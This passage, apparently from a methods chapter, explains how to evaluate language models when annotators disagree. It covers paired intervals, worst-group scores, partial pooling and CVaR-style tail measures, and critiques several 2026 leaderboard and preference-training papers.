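A win rate needs a confidence interval, and a comparison of two systems needs a paired one, which takes into account that both answered the same prompts. Suppose two systems each face the same opponent on 500 prompts, with one vote per comparison, and win 60% and 55%. If the two results are treated as independent, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of ±6.1 points. But suppose both systems win on 48% of the prompts, only the first wins on 12%, and only the second wins on 7%. The paired margin is then ±3.8 points, so the difference is statistically significant.

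The interval should also allow for votes that aren't independent. The running example has 20 votes but only four prompts and five annotators, so it contains much less information than 20 votes from different people on different prompts. Evaluators can account for this by resampling whole prompts or whole annotators instead of single votes. In Bakshi and colleagues' main dataset, the variance was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce, which makes the interval about 30% wider than one that assumes independence.

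Evaluators should report wins, ties and losses separately so that readers can apply their own rule for ties. They should also give the win rate against each named opponent, because a system that wins 60% of its votes overall may win 90% against one opponent and 30% against another.

Finally, the vote margin on each prompt shows whether people agreed. X's 80% win rate comes from margins of 5–0 on two prompts and 3–2 on the other two, so people disagreed on half the prompts.

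## Scoring methods group by group

In the running example, annotators 4 and 5, who make up group B, lose the vote on both contested prompts. An evaluator who knows each annotator's group can average the scores within groups before comparing the systems:

| System | Group A's average | Group B's average | Worst-group score | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.5 | 5.25 | 5.25 | 3.25 |
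| Y | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |

The *worst-group score* is the lowest average score that any defined group gives a system. Y beats X on this measure, although X has the higher overall mean and an 80% win rate.

The reversal depends on using scores rather than win rates. Group A prefers X in all 12 of its comparisons and group B prefers X in four of its eight, so X's lowest win rate in any group is 50% and Y's is 0%. A win rate, whether overall or for the worst group, doesn't measure how much more strongly group B feels about the contested prompts.

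The *gap between groups* is the highest group average minus the lowest. A system that everybody rates 3 has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't mean the system is good. The worst-group score avoids this problem but leaves out everyone outside the lowest group. A change that raised group A's average for Y from 7 to 9 and lowered group B's from 6.5 to 6.4 would count as a loss. The worst-group score is also only meaningful if groups use the scale in the same way. If one group gives every system low scores, the worst-group score is just that group's score. Evaluators should therefore publish all the group averages alongside the lowest one.

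Two other measures suit leaderboards with many systems. The *average rank shift* is the average distance between a system's rank within each group and its overall rank. A system that is third overall, first among younger people and sixth among older people shifts by two places and three places, an average of 2.5. *Coverage* is the share of people, or of votes, for which at least one system or ranking in a small set works well enough. The evaluator has to define "well enough".

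### The lowest of many scores is biased

Suppose an evaluator divides annotators into 22 groups and collects 100 votes from each, and the system's true win rate is 50% in every group. Each group's observed win rate then has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the lowest of the 22 observed rates will be about 40% and the highest about 60%. An evaluator who reported that one group prefers the system only 40% of the time would be mistaking chance variation for a real difference.

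The bias grows with the number of groups. If the same 2,200 votes came from three groups instead of 22, the lowest rate would average 48%. Worst-group scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks that differ in the number of groups or the number of votes per group.

Chance also makes it hard to tell which group is worst off. If one group's true rate is 45% and the other 21 are at 50%, the group at 45% will have the lowest observed rate only about one time in five.

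Larger groups are the most direct remedy. With 1,000 votes in each of the 22 groups, the lowest rate would average 47%. Evaluators who can't collect that many votes can split the ones they have, then find the lowest group with one half and score it with the other. The second score is unbiased because the luck that made the group look worst in the first half doesn't carry over. Evaluators can also use wider confidence intervals. With 100 votes per group, they need a margin of about ±15 points to be 95% sure that all 22 intervals contain their true rates, compared with ±10 for a single group.

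A *permutation test* shows whether the groups differ at all:

1. Calculate the worst-group score, or the average rank shift, with the real group labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among annotators, keeping each person's votes together.
3. Calculate the measure again, and repeat this many times.
4. Check how often the shuffled labels give a result as extreme as the real one.

In the running example, only one of the ten ways to choose two annotators for group B gives X a worst-group score as low as 5.25. A score this low would occur by chance one time in ten, too often to establish that the groups differ.

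*Partial pooling* corrects each group's estimate by moving it toward the overall result, and moves small groups further than large ones. In its simplest form:

pooled rate = overall rate + [τ² / (τ² + SE²)] · (group's rate − overall rate)

SE is the standard error of the group's observed rate, and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups, which the model estimates from the data. Suppose the overall rate is 50%, τ is 5 points and a group of 100 votes has a rate of 60%. Its pooled rate is 55%, but with 900 votes it would be 59%. If the groups differ no more than chance would predict, as in the first example, τ is close to zero and all the pooled rates stay near 50%.

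Partial pooling can also hide a real difference in a minority group. Suppose there are 22 groups with 100 votes each, and the true rate is 50% in 21 of them and 30% in the other. The standard deviation between groups, τ, is then only about 4 points, and the model will typically estimate the exceptional group's rate at about 41%. The evaluator should report each group's raw rate and number of votes alongside the pooled estimate.

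### HUMAINE and differences by age

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) applies partial pooling on a large scale. Its framework, HUMAINE, compares 28 language models using judgments from 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers recruited participants for 22 strata, each defined by country and one of age, ethnicity or political affiliation, so one person could belong to three strata.

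Participants chose their own topic and sent every message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or called a tie. They also compared the models on task performance, communication style, fluidity, and trust, ethics and safety.

A variant of the Bradley–Terry model with a term for ties then estimated a baseline score for each model and an adjustment for each group:

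score for this participant = baseline + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

Partial pooling keeps the adjustments small unless the votes support larger ones. The statistical model's starting assumption is that a typical adjustment would turn an even contest into roughly 52–48 among decisive votes. The researchers then weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population. For example, if an AI model wins 60% of votes among younger people and 45% among older people, it wins 52.5% in a sample with equal numbers of each and leads its opponent. In a population that is 70% older people, it wins 49.5% and trails.

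Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided participants most. Models shifted by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, compared with 1.3 across ethnic groups and 1.5 across political ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons in the same age groups, it ranked second and tenth.

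The contrast between age and the other two divisions is more convincing than the figure of 2.8. Petrova and colleagues report the shifts without margins of error, and some shift would appear even if all groups had the same preferences. Each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model, so a model's raw win rate within a group has a standard error of around 4 percentage points. Closely matched models also swap places easily, and the researchers describe many of the lower-ranked models as statistically indistinguishable.

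The adjustments are also additive, so the effect of being over 55 is the same for every ethnic group and party. The researchers checked this assumption by looking at how often people called a tie. Combinations of two characteristics explained between 7% and 50% of the variation in tie rates across groups, beyond what each characteristic explained separately. Some of that is noise from small groups, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations. But the check covers only ties, so it could miss a model that people with one such combination particularly dislike.

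Safety is even harder to compare by group, because participants called a tie on trust, ethics and safety 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that conversations on freely chosen topics rarely reveal differences in safety. Only targeted prompts could show whether one group finds a model less safe than another does.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Their conclusion that leaderboards need demographically balanced samples is good for Prolific's business. The researchers have released the data, so others can run the shuffling test described above.

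### Do languages divide Arena's voters?

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026), the main division is language. The researchers analyzed 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), covering 52 models and 116 languages. They argue that a single ranking looks uninformative because it mixes groups with consistent but conflicting preferences.

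The paper's first piece of evidence is that many votes cancel out, meaning one voter prefers model A to model B and another prefers B to A. The share is nearly two-thirds of decisive votes in the abstract but 72.28% in the introduction, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Counting ties in the total wouldn't account for it, because that would lower 72.28% to 59%. The 72.28% figure is safer to use because it comes with a definition.

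A 72% cancellation rate is less striking than it sounds, because it means that the more popular model in a pair wins about 64% of the votes on average. In a 64–36 split, the 36 votes for one model cancel 36 of the votes for the other, so 72 of every 100 votes cancel. People with identical tastes could produce this split if the better model varied from prompt to prompt. Arena also deliberately pairs models of similar strength to tell which is better, which makes close splits more common.

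The researchers also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 0.53. They derive this from a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website. The standard formula for such scores gives:

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 0.57

Replacing 10 with e, the base of natural logarithms, gives 0.53. The paper uses base 10 in its method description and base e in its conversion table. In the paper's own ranking of the 52 models, 268 points separate first from fiftieth place, which implies a win probability of 0.82 with base 10 and 0.66 with base e. With enough votes, two models would be statistically distinguishable even if the true probability were 0.53.

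The case for grouping by language rests on separate rankings for languages, language families and their combinations with types of task. Scores in these rankings were much further apart than in the global one, by up to two orders of magnitude, which Moondra and colleagues interpret as agreement within each group. But they included any group with at least 50 votes. It takes at least 51 comparisons just to connect 52 models, and a model that wins its only two votes can get an extremely high score, so small groups produce widely spread scores by chance. The researchers found smaller spreads in random groups, but that rules out chance only if those groups were as small as the language groups.

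The researchers also judged each group's ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. A ranking with 52 adjustable scores can match 50 votes almost perfectly and still predict the next 50 poorly.

A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner a probability of at least 1 − λ. In the paper's best-known result, five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking. The paper's chart marks λ = 0.35, which requires a probability of at least 65%.

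This comparison heavily favors the five rankings, because a vote counts as covered if any one of them predicts it. Any ranking with widely spaced scores, paired with its exact reverse, would cover every vote, even if people voted at random. Five random rankings of this kind would each cover about half of the votes and together about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The 96% therefore isn't evidence for the researchers' conclusion that voters fall into five clusters. The rankings selected at λ = 0.35 came from Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic coding prompts and Romanian prompts that required domain knowledge, so none of them obviously fits a German voter.

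They also selected six models that cover twice as many votes as the global top six. Each voter saw only two models, so the researchers inferred voters' opinions of the rest from the same set of rankings. This result therefore has the same weaknesses.

A fair test would choose the ranking for each vote in advance, using only the language and task, and measure how well it predicts votes not used to fit the rankings. Grouping by language may well pass this test, since Grok 4 ranked third overall but last for the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa. However, this might be because the model writes worse Arabic, not because Arabic speakers have different tastes. A developer would use better training data to fix poor Arabic, but would change the answers to suit different tastes.

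Switching evaluations can also change a model's rank much more than switching between HUMAINE's age groups. The same version of Magistral Medium is among the top five of 28 models in HUMAINE and last of 52 in the Arena ranking, though both rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first. The cause is unclear because the two projects differ in participants, languages and conversation length, and possibly in the models' settings.

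### A ranking for each person

The smallest possible group is one person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each cast at least 25 votes, out of 13,383 users in a 2023 dataset. It compared each user's ranking with the global one by calculating their correlation across only the models that user had judged. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users were below 0.1. With Elo scores, which start equal and move by a limited amount after each vote, the average was 0.43.

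Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the global ranking misleads most users. However, rankings from so few votes would differ from the global one even if everyone had the same preferences. A user who casts 25 votes among 20 models judges each model only two or three times. If the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, that user's ranking would correlate with the true one at roughly 0.43. At 59 votes, about the study's average number of prompts per user, the correlation would be roughly 0.59. The Elo result is therefore not far from what users with identical preferences could produce.

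The difference between 0.04 and 0.43 also comes from the scoring method, since the votes are the same. The researchers suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. With so few votes, it is also more sensitive to luck, because it can give an extreme score to a model that won or lost its only comparison, while Elo leaves that model near its starting score. Splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models separately from each half would help show whether the difference reflects preferences or luck. If a user's two rankings agree no better with each other than with the global ranking, there is no evidence of a personal ranking.

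The researchers also predicted users' scores from their topics and writing style. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo scores and 12% for Bradley–Terry scores, compared with predicting the average for everyone. The test covered only 18 users, and the researchers chose the prediction models by their results on the same users, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

### Leaderboards that leave room for a minority

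Ranking separately for every group or person requires many votes, and someone must define the groups. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) instead seeks a single ranking in which every large group has something it likes near the top, including groups that nobody has defined.

They use a condition from the theory of committee elections called *local stability*. The top k models are locally stable if at most 1/k of users prefer any given outside model to all k of them. For a top three, the limit is one third.

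Suppose that 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard follows the majority and puts a, b and c on top. This top three is unstable because 40% of users prefer f to all three. Replacing c with f makes it stable, because the majority keeps its favorite, a, and the minority gets its favorite, f.

Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population in which every pair of models gets the same vote shares as in the first, but every user's favorite is a, b or c. In that population, the original top three serves everyone. Evaluators can't tell the two populations apart from vote shares alone, so they need several comparisons from the same user.

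The researchers' algorithm works in rounds. It picks a few models that serve many users well, sets those users aside, and repeats the process for the rest. The number of comparisons it needs per user is roughly proportional to k. The researchers prove that, for any k, no excluded model will be preferred to the whole selection by more than about 16/k of users. For a top ten (k = 10), that limit is 160%, so it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is also weaker when the algorithm has to produce a full ranking.

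In a simulation based on Arena data, the Bradley–Terry leaderboard was unstable at only a few cutoffs. The simulation used the top 20 models and users whose preferences clustered around the rankings for 20 categories of prompt. When users stayed close to their category's ranking, the leaderboard was unstable for the top four and the top five. With more variety within the clusters, it was unstable only for the top five, and with the most variety it was always stable. Both versions of the new method were stable throughout. Because the clusters represent kinds of task, the simulation doesn't show how often real groups of people are left out.

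The algorithm can't be run on existing votes, because it chooses each user's next comparison as it goes along. It also assumes that a user always ranks the models in the same order, though someone may prefer one model for code and another for poetry.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also use the worst-group score as a training target. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method. It adds a description of the annotator's group to each prompt, so the model can learn to answer groups differently, and minimizes the DPO loss of whichever group has the highest loss.

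The algorithm gives each group a weight and raises it as the group's losses accumulate. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9, multiplying each weight by the exponential of the group's loss and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.38 and 0.62. The next training step counts the second group's judgments more heavily. On survey data about global opinions, Ramesh and colleagues report better results for the worst-performing groups and smaller differences in loss between groups. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance, and they also explore a compromise between the two goals.

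A group's loss can be high because the model serves it badly or because its labels contain many errors. If 40% of a group's labels are random flips, even the best possible model has an average loss of 0.67 on that group, compared with 0.33 for a group with 10% flips. The algorithm would keep giving weight to the noisier group after there was nothing left to learn from it. Developers should therefore estimate each group's error rate, for example with repeated judgments, before they conclude from a high loss that the model serves the group badly.

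In a later experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on feedback from different groups. The model trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than the one trained on conservatives' ratings, and the model trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.7 points higher than the one trained on Black participants' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity results by 3.4 points. But an automated judge scored all the answers, so the results show whose feedback brought a model closer to that judge's standard, not whether each group got a model it liked better.

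### Who chooses the groups

A worst-group score protects only the groups that someone has defined. If the evaluator in the running example had put annotators 1 and 4 in one group and the other three in another, X's group averages would be 6.9 and 7.4, and Y's would be 6.75 and 6.8. X would win on the worst-group score as well, because each group would mix the two tastes. A developer who tries several groupings after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one, so evaluators should publish the groups before they collect the votes.

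Researchers usually choose demographic groups because people can easily report their age or ethnicity, and because laws and public debate often concern these categories. They still have to decide which categories to include. HUMAINE's analysis leaves out gender, education and social class. Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, so an evaluation that leaves out gender can miss this disagreement.

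The labels are also weak predictors of any individual's judgments. In the same study, agreement about toxicity among people of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. Some of this disagreement is annotator noise, but some probably comes from differences in taste that the categories don't capture. Narrower groups don't solve the problem, because they soon contain too few observations. When Petrova and colleagues combined age, ethnicity and politics, 47% of the resulting groups had fewer than 100 observations.

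An alternative is to group people by what they prefer. An evaluator could use half of the prompts to find out which annotators like long answers and which like short ones, and then score the systems for each group on the other half. The prompts need to be separate because groups formed and compared using the same votes will always appear to disagree. Preference groups may predict satisfaction better than demographic groups, but an evaluator still needs demographic groups to check whether a system treats, say, older people worse.

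Even a well-chosen group has an average that can hide bad results, as group B's 5.25 for X hides a 3 and a 2.

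## Measuring the worst outcomes

A *tail measure* scores a system by its worst results instead of its typical ones. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that averages can hide rare but severe failures. In a pilot for a larger survey, Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results. With so few papers, the 95% interval for the share that report such results runs from 17% to 69%.

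The most common tail measure is *CVaR*, or conditional value at risk, the average score over a stated worst fraction of outcomes. Papers usually give the fraction but often leave implicit which set of outcomes it is taken from.

### Prompts, people or samples

In the running example, the outcomes could be prompts, people or individual ratings:

| What counts as one outcome | Worst fraction | X | Y |
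|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt's average rating | One quarter (1 of 4) | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| An annotator's average rating | One fifth (1 of 5) | 5.25 | 6.5 |
| A single rating | One fifth (4 of 20) | 2.5 | 6.0 |

Y beats X each time, and its lead grows from 0.4 to 3.5 points. Averaging over annotators first removes most of X's low tail, because the three 9s and two 2s on prompt 4 average to 6.2. Averaging each person's ratings over prompts keeps more of the tail, and here it gives the same figures as the worst-group score.

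Averaging ratings by prompt reveals requests that a system handles badly for most people, while averaging by annotator reveals people whom it serves badly overall. Using single ratings reveals any bad experience, but this measure is the most exposed to annotator noise, since one careless click can count among the worst outcomes.

Language models add another source of bad outcomes, because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Imagine two systems whose good answers score 8 and whose failures score 1. The first fails on a random tenth of its answers to every prompt. The second always fails on the same tenth of prompts. Both average 7.3, but their tails look very different:

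| Worst tenth of | Random failures | Failures on certain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| All answers pooled | 1 | 1 |
| Prompt averages | 7.3 | 1 |
| Answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts | 1 | 7.3 |

Regenerating the answer usually fixes a random failure but doesn't help when the system always fails on a prompt. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train on the version in the last row, so their objective is barely affected by the second system's problem. They argue that no single tail fraction suits every use. Someone deploying a medical assistant may care about the worst 1% of answers, while the same caution could make a creative writing tool dull. Their model therefore takes the fraction as an input, so users can change it without retraining.

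### Quantiles and CVaR

A *quantile* marks the edge of the tail, while CVaR also reflects how bad the outcomes in the tail are. The 20% quantile, known in finance as value at risk, is the lowest score with at least 20% of outcomes at or below it. For X's 20 ratings, it is 3. If annotators 4 and 5 had each rated X's answer to prompt 4 as 0 instead of 2, the quantile would still be 3, but CVaR would fall from 2.5 to 1.5.

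Rating scales with few levels need care at the cutoff, because many outcomes share the same score. The worst half of X's five ratings for prompt 3 consists of two 3s and half of a 9, which average 4.2. Averaging every score at or below the quantile, a common shortcut, would include all three 9s and give 6.6. The following formula counts the right share:

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds t, of t − E[max(t − R, 0)] / α

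R is the rating, E is the average over outcomes, and α is the fraction of outcomes counted as the worst. For prompt 3, the best threshold is 9, which gives 9 − 2.4/0.5 = 4.2.

CVaR labels can also confuse readers. The worst 10% of outcomes may appear as "CVaR at 0.1" in a paper about satisfaction and "CVaR at 0.9" in a paper about harm, where high scores are bad.

### Penalties for spread

Two other measures use all the ratings but lower a system's score when they vary. The simpler one is a *mean–dispersion score*:

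mean − λ · standard deviation

The other is the *entropic value*, an average that gives low scores extra weight:

V = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−βR)]

The evaluator chooses λ or β, and larger values penalize variation more. The *risk premium* is the mean minus V, or how much the penalty costs. On prompt 3, X's and Y's answers have the same mean, and every other measure favors Y:

| Measure, over the five annotators | X | Y |
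|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| CVaR, worst fifth | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean − 1 standard deviation | 3.66 | 6.11 |
| Entropic value, β = 0.1 | 6.16 | 6.59 |
| Entropic value, β = 1 | 3.91 | 6.48 |

At β = 1, the risk premium is 2.69 for X and 0.12 for Y.

CVaR over the worst fifth rises only when the least satisfied fifth of annotators give higher ratings. The entropic value rises when any rating rises, but much more for low ratings than for high ones. A mean–dispersion score includes a penalty for disagreement, so an unusually high rating can lower it. Suppose all five annotators rate an answer 6, and then one raises her rating to 10. The mean rises from 6 to 6.8, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 1.6. With λ = 1, the score falls from 6 to 5.2, although nobody likes the answer less. The entropic value at β = 1 rises slightly, to 6.22.

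The right β depends on the rating scale. For small β, V is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance, and as β grows, V approaches the lowest rating. If the evaluators in the running example had used a scale from 0 to 100, β = 1 would put V for X's answer at 30.9, just above its lowest rating of 30. They would need β = 0.1 to get 39.1, the equivalent of the original 3.91. Multiplying every score by a constant changes the risk premium, although adding a constant does not. Researchers who report entropic values from a reward model should therefore state how they scaled the scores, since those scores have no natural unit.

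### Reweighting the annotators

The entropic value is also the answer to a worst-case question. Suppose the future users of a system differ from its annotators, and an adversary can choose how much each annotator counts. The adversary pays a charge for moving away from equal weights. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, a method that selects answers by entropic value and reports lower tail risk as a result, use this equivalence:

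V = the smallest value, over all weightings, of [reweighted average + (1/β) · Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original weights]

The divergence here uses natural logarithms. The adversary does best by multiplying each annotator's weight by exp(−βR) and rescaling the weights to sum to 1. For X's answer to prompt 3 at β = 1, this raises the combined weight of annotators 4 and 5 from 40% to 99.6%. The reweighted average is 3.02 and the divergence penalty is 0.89, for a total of 3.91. For Y's answer, the combined weight of the same two annotators rises only to 64%, because their ratings differ from the others' by just one point.

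Unlike the worst-group score, this calculation needs no group labels. It gives more weight to the lowest ratings on each prompt, whether they come from dissatisfied annotators or from mistakes. If all five annotators would rate an answer 9 and one of them enters a 3 by accident, the mean drops from 9 to 7.8, while V at β = 1 drops from 9 to 4.6. Evaluators who use large values of β should ask annotators to confirm their lowest ratings.

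CVaR follows from a different restriction on the adversary, who faces no penalty for changing the weights but can't multiply anyone's weight by more than 1/α. Mean–dispersion scores correspond to a third restriction, based on squared changes in the weights, as long as the worst weighting has no negative weights. That condition fails in the example with one rating of 10. At λ = 1, the formula gives the annotator who gave the 10 a weight of −20% and the others 30% each, so her higher rating lowers the score.

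Zou and colleagues also derive the mean–dispersion score as a cautious estimate of the mean. When an answer has only a few ratings, its true mean could be well below the observed one, by a margin that grows with the standard deviation. For this estimate, λ should shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the number of annotators n grows, but a penalty for disagreement should not shrink. If a thousand people rated X's answer to prompt 3 and 40% of them gave it a 3, we would know the mean almost exactly, but those 40% would be just as dissatisfied. A paper that uses this score should therefore state which problem its penalty addresses. Zou and colleagues don't claim that the standard deviation is equivalent to a tail measure such as CVaR.

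### Noise can look like a tail

When each prompt has only a few ratings, the lowest-scoring prompts look worse than they are. Suppose every prompt has the same true quality, five annotators rate each one, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1. Each prompt's average then has a standard error of 0.45. The lowest 10% of a normal distribution averages 1.75 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest-scoring 10% of prompts will appear about 0.8 points below average. With 20 annotators per prompt, the apparent gap would still be 0.4.

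The error matters less when prompts really differ in quality. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the worst tenth is 1.75 points below average but appears to be 1.92 points below.

This bias is larger when a system's ratings vary more. If one system's ratings have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the false gap doubles to about 1.6 points. Averaging over annotators therefore doesn't entirely remove disagreement from a prompt-level tail, because some of it remains as noise.

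Evaluators can check the size of the problem by splitting each prompt's annotators in two, as with worst-group scores, and using one half to choose the worst prompts and the other to score them. The resulting estimate tends to be too high, because some of the chosen prompts won't really be among the worst, while the ordinary estimate tends to be too low. If the two are close, noise is not creating much of the tail.

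### Training against bad matchups

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) proposes risk-sensitive preference games. These modify Nash learning, in which two language models compete for votes. They replace each answer's average chance of beating the opponent's answers with its conditional value at risk (CVaR) or entropic value. An answer that usually wins but loses badly to some alternatives then scores lower than one that wins steadily.

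The framework can apply a tail measure to prompts, to the model's sampled answers, to groups of annotators or to the opponent's answers. The main experiments apply it to the opponent's answers, but the evaluation measures performance on the worst prompts. Training against the opponent's hardest-to-beat answers might help on those prompts, but the objective doesn't target them directly.

The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma-2 model on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on four sets of prompts. One set was random, one contained prompts on which the preferred answer was not the safe one, and two contained prompts with severe and mild safety violations. Each system wrote four answers per prompt and competed against three other chatbots and five versions of the starting model with different amounts of randomness. Models rather than people judged the answers, and a system scored a *combined win* if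 one classifier preferred its answer and another model rated it less harmful.

The table compares training on average win rates with training on entropic value, the most successful of the five risk-sensitive versions. The last two columns show the worst-quarter CVaR divided by the mean, where 100% would mean equal results on every prompt.

| Prompts | Number | Worst 12.5%, average training | Worst 12.5%, entropic training | Gain on worst 25% | CVaR/mean, average training | CVaR/mean, entropic training |
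|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 27.1 ± 12.3% | 37.1 ± 9.5% | 6.6 points | 55.6% | 61.9% |
| Preference conflicts with safety | 100 | 33.8 ± 9.7% | 40.3 ± 8.9% | 6.4 points | 58.9% | 64.4% |
| Severe violations | 100 | 57.2 ± 5.7% | 60.9 ± 4.8% | 3.7 points | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Mild violations | 136 | 50.8 ± 7.0% | 53.6 ± 7.1% | 3.1 points | 72.0% | 74.2% |

Horwitz and colleagues conclude that risk-sensitive training consistently improves the tail, and that its advantage increases further into the tail on all four sets. Their results support neither claim well. With five risk-sensitive versions tested on four sets, the worst-quarter average improved in 13 of 20 cases. The best version's advantage grew only on random prompts, from 6.6 points in the worst 25% to 10 points in the worst 12.5%, and hardly changed on the other three sets.

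The worst 12.5% of 100 prompts is also only about a dozen prompts. If the margins in the table are 95% intervals and the two results are independent, the 10-point difference on random prompts has a margin of error of about 15.5 points. Both systems answered the same prompts, so a paired interval might be narrower.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that the risk-sensitive models learned from eight sampled opponent answers at a time, while the average-trained model in the table learned from one. Extra samples may help even without a tail measure. When the researchers compared models that all used eight samples, they found the two kinds of training "largely indistinguishable" on random prompts, the set with the largest gain in the table. They report a clearer advantage for the risk-sensitive models on severe violations, which is better evidence for the method.

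Like the gap between groups, the ratio of CVaR to the mean looks perfect for a system that does equally badly everywhere. Noise also lowers the ratio. If a system has a 50% chance of winning every comparison and each prompt has 32 independent comparisons, its worst quarter of prompts will appear to average about 39%, giving a ratio of 78% when the true ratio is 100%. The risk-sensitive models' results varied less between answers to the same prompt, which is useful in itself but also makes their prompt averages less noisy. Part of their measured advantage on the worst prompts could therefore come from this lower noise rather than from better true averages.

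### When failures are too rare to see

Even when a test finds no failures, the system may still fail at a low rate. If it fails with probability p, independently on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 500 trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%, so 500 trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the failure rate. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 0.6% failure rate, a system with a million users a day could still fail 6,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

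CVaR can't account for failures that don't appear in the sample. Suppose ordinary answers score 8 and failures score 0. In 500 trials with no failures, the worst 1% of answers average 8. But if the true failure rate were 0.6%, the worst 1% of all answers would average 3.2. Evaluators should therefore report the upper bound on the failure rate alongside the CVaR.

One response is to sample more from the situations where failures begin. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, do this for systems that work in several steps, such as a language model that answers a question and then reviews its answer. Running the whole process repeatedly spends most of the budget on ordinary runs. If evaluators can restart it from any intermediate situation, they can choose where to spend their samples:

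1. Take a few pilot samples in every situation and build a rough model of the process.
2. Use the model to calculate how much each sample would move the estimated CVaR, and how widely that effect varies within each situation.
3. Divide most of the remaining samples in proportion to that variation, and spread the rest evenly as a precaution.
4. Calculate the final CVaR from the new samples only.

If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 in one situation and 3 in another, the second gets three times as many samples. Bourigault and colleagues give an example with ten situations that occur equally often and whose scores have the same mean and variance, but only one can produce results below the tail cutoff. With a large budget, the best allocation has one-tenth the mean squared error of equal sampling.

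The pilot can miss the rare outcomes that matter, so the method then sends too few samples to the most dangerous situations. The researchers tested the method on 50 multiple-choice questions, with six language models that could review their answers several times. In runs of six model calls, the basic method had 38% more error than equal sampling for one model and 77% more for another. A safer version averages the calculated allocation with one based on how often each situation occurs. It had 6 to 9% of the error of equal sampling, and the lowest error of any method for five of the six models.

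That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because equal sampling uses much of its budget on situations that rarely occur. Complete runs are a more natural alternative. On questions about financial reports, the safer version's error was 68 to 88% of that of complete runs when tested with one language model and larger budgets, but complete runs did better with another model. The tests drew from recorded distributions of model answers, so they measure statistical accuracy and not the cost of running the models live.

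The method doesn't apply directly to ordinary chatbot ratings, which have no intermediate steps to restart from. The same principle might still help an evaluator decide where to collect more ratings. Prompts whose ratings vary around the tail cutoff should get more ratings than prompts that always score well, provided that the evaluator scores them with new annotators.

### When CVaR repeats the mean

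Bourigault and colleagues also identify a case in which CVaR adds nothing to the mean. It arises when most outcomes get the highest possible score and the share of lower scores is smaller than the tail fraction α. The tail then contains every imperfect outcome, plus enough perfect ones to fill it, so:

CVaR = [mean − (1 − α) · highest score] / α

Suppose one system scores 5 on 4% of prompts and 10 on the rest, while another scores 0 on 2% of prompts and 10 on the rest. Both have a mean of 9.8, and both average 8 over the worst 10%. The second system's complete failures become visible only in a smaller tail, such as the worst 2%, where the first system averages 5 and the second averages 0.

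A smaller tail requires more data, since the worst 2% of 500 prompts is only ten. An evaluator must therefore choose a fraction small enough to separate severe failures from mild ones but large enough to measure. If nearly all imperfect outcomes fit inside the chosen tail, reporting the failure rate and the average severity is more informative than adding a CVaR.

This case is realistic for tasks with correct answers. On the financial questions, allocating samples to estimate the mean did at least as well as allocating them for CVaR in all 16 comparisons. The case is less likely with satisfaction ratings, because ordinary answers rarely all get the top score. In the running example, neither X nor Y received a 10.

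### Keeping the tail under a limit

An evaluation can also set a limit on the tail and adjust the system to meet it. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this without retraining the language model. They use an automated scorer to filter its answers and human ratings to decide how strict the filter must be. High scores mean more harm:

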